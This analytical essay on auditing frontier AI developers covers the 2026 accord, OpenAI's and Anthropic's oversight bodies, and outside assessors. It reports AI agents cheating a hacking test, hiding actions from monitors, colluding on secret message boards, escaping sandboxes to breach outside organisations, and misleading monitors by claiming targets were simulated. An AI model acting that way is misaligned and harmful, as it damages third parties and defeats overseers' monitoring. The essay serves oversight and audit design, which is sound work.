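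An external evaluator then searches for anything the internal team overlooked and finds a sixth tool missing from the team's list. Engineers connect both tools, the internal team repeats its tests, and the board committee steps in if the repair is late or the monitor fails again. If the evaluator had only read the internal team's report instead of doing its own search, it would have confirmed the 80% figure and missed the sixth tool.

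The accord allows either approach. It has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, testing methods, or publication of the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules about who may do them. But the article's example is fair. If a firm helps design a company's controls and then reports favourably on them, readers have good reason to doubt the report.

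### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes controls that change as a model develops. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a computer environment that it should not be able to leave. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once the public can use it, OpenAI adds protections against misuse. Three kinds of bodies check or oversee this work.

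| Body | Members | Power | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors, including Zico Kolter (chair) and Paul Christiano | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Reads reports and meets staff |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company | Recommends safeguards | Judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient |
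| Outside assessors | Researchers from four organisations | Report their findings | Run their own tests, with limited access |

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company. Its powers come from agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Under these agreements, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The mission is to ensure that highly advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

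This rule addresses the pressure that leads managers to put off repairs. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Under a narrow reading, releasing a model a month early could count as an ordinary business decision.

Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Other releases were delayed because members wanted more information before their final review. Kolter said nobody had resisted.

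That is better evidence than most companies can offer of a board committee using its authority. However, OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened. Its members may have spotted a weakness that staff had missed or acted on a problem that staff brought to them. Both are useful, but only the first would show that the committee can detect defects.

According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, an early description of the committee, members receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and meet safety and security staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to support its oversight work, although it had hired people to make grants. The restructuring agreements require the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs.

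The committee's lack of staff is a serious weakness if it continues. The committee can stop a release, but it relies on the company to tell it when to do so. Three or four engineers on its staff could repeat a sample of the company's safety tests before each release and tell the members where their results differed from the company's.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A reassuring briefing is less likely to satisfy a member who starts with that view. Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

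Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded OpenAI a year after the restructuring on its duties under the law and the California agreement. The website concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The grade comes from critics who think the arrangement was never realistic, but the overlap between the boards is a real problem for the directors' independence. A director who has just approved a sales target for the company may find it hard to vote for a delay that would make the company miss it.

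Kolter and Christiano are the two exceptions, and both are on the safety committee, so the committee is better protected than one would expect from the figures for the whole board. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain describes this as a possible conflict of interest, because a customer might want early access to a model that the directors are considering delaying.

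### Who judges whether safeguards are sufficient

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, the Safety Advisory Group sits below the board and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The group resembles the committee that advised the manager of the Point Beach plant. The plant had to report the committee's disagreements with the manager to its offsite reviewers. OpenAI's directors should likewise automatically receive every recommendation from the group that the leadership rejects, with the reasons.

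The advisory group cannot also serve as the accord's internal team. Its members help decide which safeguards are sufficient, so they belong to the second line and should not audit those safeguards. The internal team would need separate people to check whether engineers have installed the recommended safeguards and whether the safeguards work.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses the most serious risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An auditor could check whether the work is still being done by listing the team's tasks and asking who now does each one. NRC staff did much the same when Nuclear Management Company wanted to stop using its offsite committees. If the company can't name anyone for a task, it has a gap, whatever it calls the team.

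### Two sets of rules

Auditors who check compliance need a written standard, and OpenAI has two. The first is its *Preparedness Framework*. It published the second in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

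The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, mostly applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only where a model might get round the company's oversight. Not For Private Gain argues that the framework is weaker in other ways. Under the older policy, OpenAI works with outsiders on evaluations and tests of its safeguards, whereas the newer one says only that the company may seek their input.

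California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer policy. A legal department with a limited audit budget may therefore want auditors to concentrate on that policy, even though the older one contains stronger commitments. A board committee can prevent this by asking for audits against both policies.

The newer policy does give auditors something useful to check, because OpenAI has to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. In the invented company with six software tools, the reasoning might depend on the monitor reading everything the agents do. An auditor could check every month whether engineers had given the agents a new tool without connecting it to the monitor, a question with a much clearer answer than whether the model is safe.

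The policy requires less after an incident. OpenAI says it investigates the root cause and takes steps to address it, but only that it "may" conduct a retrospective, if needed, to record lessons and deal with unfinished actions. BP's experience suggests that someone independent of the engineers should check every repair to an important safeguard.

Rules can also fall behind the technology. OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, although it had said it would review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of dangerous ability, because the framework did not specify safeguards for that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had classified a model called Astra as critical for cyberattacks by September 2026 without publishing the update.

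In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy and had paused much of its work on Astra until that work could meet a tougher security standard (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). But auditors had no published list of safeguards to compare with what the engineers had built. They could still have tested the safeguards by attacking them, which is one reason not to depend on compliance audits when a technology is changing quickly.

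Information security has more settled standards. OpenAI says that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support its security programme. In these evaluations, outside accountants test whether a company's controls have worked over a period of months. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests would roughly keep up with new models at the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cited.

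### Anthropic's trust

Directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, now make up a majority of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The trust is meant to hold the company to its mission, and *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) calls it genuinely innovative.

Choosing directors is an indirect way to improve safety controls. If directors repeatedly ignore audit findings, the trust can appoint others when it has the chance. But trustees still need someone to test whether a safeguard works and tell them the result.

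Yoshino and Lemos also criticise the trust's secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, and outsiders poorly understand the powers that let shareholders override the trust. Trustees serve only one year, which gives them little time to learn how the company works. A trustee who wants another term may also hesitate to start a dispute, depending on who decides reappointments.

The two critics belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. They want AI companies to create independent bodies with funding that the companies cannot withdraw, fixed terms for members, and published decisions. Meta must follow the board's decisions on whether to remove a post. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its count Meta has adopted about 75% of them, wholly or in part.

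That record is encouraging, but the people proposing this model work in it, and a company that adopted a recommendation "in part" may have left out the part that mattered. Checking safety controls also requires a different kind of evidence. Members of the Oversight Board can read a disputed post and decide whether it broke the rules, but they could not judge a cyberattack filter by reading its description, so an equivalent body for AI would need engineers.

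One of their proposals, which would be easy to adopt, would require the company to reply in public to every recommendation, including those it was free to reject. British nuclear managers already have to answer letters of safety concern from their internal regulators. A public reply would also let outsiders see if the company gives the same excuse two years in a row.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

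Companies have also begun to let outsiders work on their premises. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

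| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
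| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the announcements at length and contains much of what is public about the terms. METR, for example, can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within the training run that the agreement covers. This is a sensible compromise for a first assessment if the run is important, though METR could not investigate a problem elsewhere.

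Transluce's work is close to auditing the auditors, because it can look for kinds of bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests don't cover. If OpenAI tests for ten kinds and the models are capable of twelve, repeating OpenAI's tests will never reveal the other two. Transluce also plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results influence decisions to release a model.

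Apollo will examine four claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine its controls, that difficult tests do not provoke models to try, that models have not tried during use inside OpenAI, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is reassuring only if the monitoring is good. If models had made five attempts and staff had a 50% chance of noticing each one, there would be only a 3% chance that staff noticed none. If staff had a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, that figure would be 77%.

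Goodfire's role is harder to describe as an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training, which thezvi compares to contract work. This help is valuable, but it would give Goodfire a stake in the corrections, so another assessor should check any safeguard Goodfire helps to improve.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. An assessor could find that a model's behaviour in training was acceptable without learning that managers had skipped a required review. OpenAI's internal team could fill this gap, provided it reports to the board committee rather than to the managers who may have skipped the review.

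### What the pilot review found

An earlier exercise suggests that outsiders can find serious defects quickly. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Even if both had worked every day, they would have spent only 44 person-days on the review.

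The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions.

The first weakness shows why auditors should test a whole safeguard and not just its main part. If a monitor recognises 95% of the dangerous actions it reads, but agents can hide half of their dangerous actions from it, it will catch only 47.5% of the total. It will still score 95% when engineers test it on recorded actions, because none of those are hidden.

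OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI may well have repaired them properly, but Cherry Point's closed finding on its fire-water systems shows why someone should check. Retesting would take much less time than the original review, since the researchers already know how to exploit each weakness and would only need to add some variations.

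OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not reveal what it had removed, though they expected greater transparency in future. Some secrecy is reasonable because full publication could help an attacker. But the members of OpenAI's board committee have a much stronger claim to the full report than the public, because they are supposed to make sure that managers fix the defects.

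Apollo's agreement is better in this respect because OpenAI may ask it to remove information that is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It will publish two reports. Six people will work for four months, a total of about 500 working days, which is more than ten times what the pilot had.

### Whom the assessors can talk to

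Employees often know where a safeguard is weak, so access to them can be as valuable as access to the code. Apollo's assessors can speak to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said such interviews help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

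OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The company also has a legitimate reason to be cautious, because assessors could take its secrets to a competitor. But it could set up a confidential channel for employees without giving assessors access to all its files. An engineer could tell an assessor which test to run, and the assessor could get the evidence by running it.

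For now, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and gives Apollo a reason to look for physical or digital evidence instead of relying on what people say.

The rule does little for employees who fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, apparently over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three also wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press.

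They are in a dispute with OpenAI, and their letter cannot settle whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, the dismissals can affect other employees, because an engineer who thinks they could be fired for talking to an assessor will probably say less, even if they have misunderstood the rules. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors and by having the board committee review any dismissal that involves such a conversation.

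Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation has an interest in the dispute because it is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound. A company may need to exclude someone who works for a competitor, but if it can do so without giving a reason, it can also exclude the most persistent investigators.

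### How much confidence an assessment deserves

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, with higher levels giving greater confidence in the findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The highest levels require technical methods that are not yet ready.

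Assurance levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. A well-equipped auditor might conclude with great confidence that a company's filter is poor. An auditor who had only read the filter's manual might report no problems, but the low assurance level would give directors little reason to rely on that finding.

A single assurance level for a whole company could still hide large differences within it. Apollo may gather strong evidence about one set of models while nobody examines how managers decide to release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audits to cover such decisions, as well as information security and models that a company uses only internally. Directors should therefore ask for a separate assurance level for each subject.

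### Relying on voluntary arrangements

Supporters of the accord can point out that companies know far more about their models than regulators do. The National Law Review sees a legitimate argument for regulating how companies govern themselves and letting them choose the technical methods. A law requiring independent tests of whatever filter a company uses would remain useful much longer than one requiring a particular filter, which could be out of date within a year.

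Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. The accord gives the public a standard for judging the companies that signed it. If one of them has no internal audit team a year from now, its directors will have to explain why it has not kept its leader's promise.

But a company can deliver less than it voluntarily promised. Altman promised access like an employee's. The four agreements that followed give much narrower access, in some cases for only a few weeks. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, and the access may well expand. Under the accord alone, nobody could require OpenAI to start a second phase if the first produced embarrassing results.

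California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that he said showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that it would not give an assessor. But lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong, and engineers who expect one may become more careful about what they put in writing.

The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. They could make the external audits more independent without waiting for legislation. Each company could pay into a common fund, which would assign auditors to companies and pay a second team to recheck some of the auditors' findings, as in the Gujarat trial.

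A common fund would make companies' fear of losing secrets harder to ease, because the same auditors might audit one developer this year and its rival the next. The fund could require a gap between such assignments and keep all sensitive material on the developer's own computers, as OpenAI did in the pilot review. Developers would also have to give up the right to reject an auditor without stating a reason.

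## Who found the failed controls in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of outside organisations. Both companies ran the models without the safeguards used in the public versions, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. The tests therefore relied on sandboxes to keep the models away from real systems, and the sandboxes failed.

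In 1998 Lochbaum looked at who had found each safety problem at ten nuclear plants, and it was never the plants' own auditors. For the AI incidents, what happened after the discovery also matters, because OpenAI's staff noticed some of the problems weeks before the worst attack, but the tests continued.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had caught and contained the attack but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

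About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warning signs.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
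|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
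| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the on-call staff knew which test was causing the trouble and that the agents were communicating, but the problem was not corrected. Similarly, managers at Davis-Besse did little about QA's criticism in 1999.

The repairs in early July were too narrow because they closed only the route staff had found. The agents opened another one on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. If someone had restarted a small part of the test and watched for this behaviour, there would have been plenty of evidence to find.

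Someone could also have checked the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An auditor with no knowledge of hacking could have listed them and asked what a persistent agent would do when it couldn't solve one.

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the next one will be a harder test. An earlier alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops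 the agents.

Two employees reportedly warned top executives in writing, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

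Marcus is a fierce critic of the company, but the Times had seen the messages. If its account is right, the employees noticed a missing control before anything went wrong, which is the hardest part of an auditor's job. They took their warning to people responsible for the release date. It is unclear whether they could have taken it to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI deserves some credit for what it found on 19 July. Its own monitoring detected attacks on its own systems, with no visible connection to Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. They might have identified it as the victim even without its public announcement, although the attack was over by then.

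### Anthropic looked after OpenAI's disclosure

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped the tests that day, and by the next day it had found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models needed no special skill to get out of the test environments, which Irregular, an outside firm, had built. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open without either of them knowing.

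The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The first search covered 141,006 runs, and the three breaches involved six of them. An auditor who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of the six. A 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

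Checking the sandbox would have been much easier than reading transcripts. Before the test began, an auditor could have tried to open an outside website from one of the machines, and the first attempt would probably have revealed any open connection. Anthropic now expects its partners to verify before every test that the connection is closed.

The company was working hard on security at the time. In April, it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The engineers may have been excellent at finding defects,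 but nobody had assigned them to check the evaluations where the connection was open.

### The breach that the first search missed

The July search, which relied on AI agents to look through the records, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting records for METR. The records revealed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6.

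Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did and wrote. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four breaches and no others as serious.

This search was far more thorough than the first, but it relied on Claude to check Claude. Anthropic gives an example of the risk. When it tested a new monitor on the old incidents, the monitor missed the breach by a model called Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A QA auditor at Davis-Besse had made much the same mistake by accepting the plant's assurance that the reactor head was clean. The first scan of the 481 million transcripts was less vulnerable to this problem because it looked for traces such as web addresses, regardless of what the model wrote about them.

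The January breach also shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence was based partly on the weeks of public use the model had already had without major incidents.

The breach two months earlier involved an early version of the model in a test, so METR's point about public use was still true. But an outside reviewer who knew about the breach might have asked for more evidence.

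Anthropic also revised its explanation of what went wrong. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. After more tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. The second account took longer but was more reliable. Directors who received only the first would have worried about open connections but too little about the models.

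### Two ways to read the record

The table, which is not a complete list, shows who found each failure and how long it took. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations they affected. The agents affected more than 100 organisations, according to a Guardian report cited in Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026).

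| Incident | When it began | Who found it | Delay | Earlier role of internal auditors or a board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicating inside OpenAI | 12 May | An internal team | About two weeks | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its agents | Five days at most for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Unknown; OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it is unclear who did so |
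| Three breaches by Claude models | From April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Unknown |
| Fourth breach by a Claude model | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | At least six months | Unknown |
| Unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a British government test | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test and reported it on 4 August | Unknown | Unknown |

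The incidents can be read as failures of the companies' internal checks. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Anthropic did not notice its breaches for months and started looking only after a competitor had published its own. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing it had told him suggested its systems would ever have caught the breaches.

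The other reading is that internal reviews uncovered cases that might otherwise have stayed hidden. This counts strongly in Anthropic's favour, because at least two of its victims did not know that anyone had broken in, and the company could have kept quiet. Anthropic found its own failures and reported them within a week, which BP's refineries often did not do.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different checks. The routine checks, such as monitoring the tests and reading a sample of the records, failed to prevent the breaches or find them promptly. The special searches worked fairly well once someone had a reason to look, which in Anthropic's case came from outside the company.

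A company could make this kind of search part of somebody's job, as American nuclear plants did with their safety engineering groups. Anthropic reacted quickly to OpenAI's disclosure, but a unit that only reacts to other companies' accidents will always be late to find a new kind of failure. In January, nobody had yet published anything that would have prompted a search.

Controls can also fail without an attack. Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026. It is unclear who noticed it. An auditor could have looked for it by listing every place where people used the models and checking whether the filters were on.

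### What METR could and could not investigate

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI on six days in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

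The first visit was planned for two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. This suggests OpenAI wanted more than a superficial review, since it could have left the gaps unfilled.

But METR could not answer the main questions an auditor would ask: why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, and whether the new safeguards would work. Its investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 July onwards and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover root causes and the developer's countermeasures, which could take weeks or months.

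OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted in the report every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

METR's researchers also disclosed that they knew a report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. METR depends on AI companies for access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants for fees, and either kind of dependence can lead auditors to soften their wording.

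OpenAI's own investigators may now have a reason to be cautious too. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this.

### New rules for stopping a test

Under OpenAI's most useful new rule, responders to the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the tests would continue unless the on-call staff saw a reason to stop them. OpenAI is also clarifying who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

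The rule still depends on the people who judge the warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

An internal auditor could check a sample of the dismissed alerts. Suppose responders dismiss 200 alerts in a month, 10 of which were real. An auditor who re-examines 40 at random, and judges them correctly, has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The auditor should not belong to the team that runs the tests, because that team loses time whenever the tests are paused.

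OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use software tools, including the kind of test that went wrong in July. It is building tools to shut down tests quickly and is using its own models to attack its sandboxes. A shutdown tool, like a relief valve, sits idle most of the time, so it needs regular testing. An OpenAI "kill switch" has since failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

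The former employee in that article is David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency. He argues that AI companies fix problems only after they appear and should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which use more layers of protection. More layers would have helped in July, but Davis-Besse also had layers of oversight, and each of them accepted the plant's own account.

Anthropic has also added software that watches its high-risk tests as they run, blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Partners that run hacking tests with weakened safeguards must confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what it may touch and monitor the run. Anthropic made these rules a condition for resuming outside tests.

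Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the one OpenAI made in July. It lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see records from outside the period of the breaches, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access may let METR find out whether anyone had collected the network logs and had the job of reading them, a question Casar said Anthropic had not addressed.

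Most of these changes strengthen the controls rather than the auditing of them. Anthropic's engineers were on a temporary assignment, so they can't check next year that partners still follow the rules. OpenAI also redirected staff to security and safety. It says the teams responding to the attack reported regularly to executives, but its directors' role is unclear. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for a short monthly list of the alerts that responders dismissed, the runs they paused and who approved each restart.

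### Why the incidents cannot rank the arrangements

Most of the incidents come from two companies, and it is unknown what their internal auditors or board committees had examined beforehand. Nobody can tell which audit arrangement worked better without knowing which one was in place. Anthropic's four breaches are also closer to one piece of evidence than four, because all happened in environments that the same partner had built and wrongly connected to the internet.

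A count of incidents also penalises companies that search carefully. If two companies each had four breaches, the one that finds them all will look more dangerous than the one that searches badly and finds none.

The same caution applies to anyone who reports a clean record. In a post about attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) reports that a first scan found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its tests. That may well be right, but Anthropic's first scan missed a breach.

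Better evidence would include the defects that companies found before a model caused any outside harm. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several faulty sandboxes that models had used without compromising anything beyond them. If every developer recorded each such fault, who found it and how long it had existed, researchers could compare internal auditors with monitoring software and outside reviewers on hundreds of cases instead of a handful.
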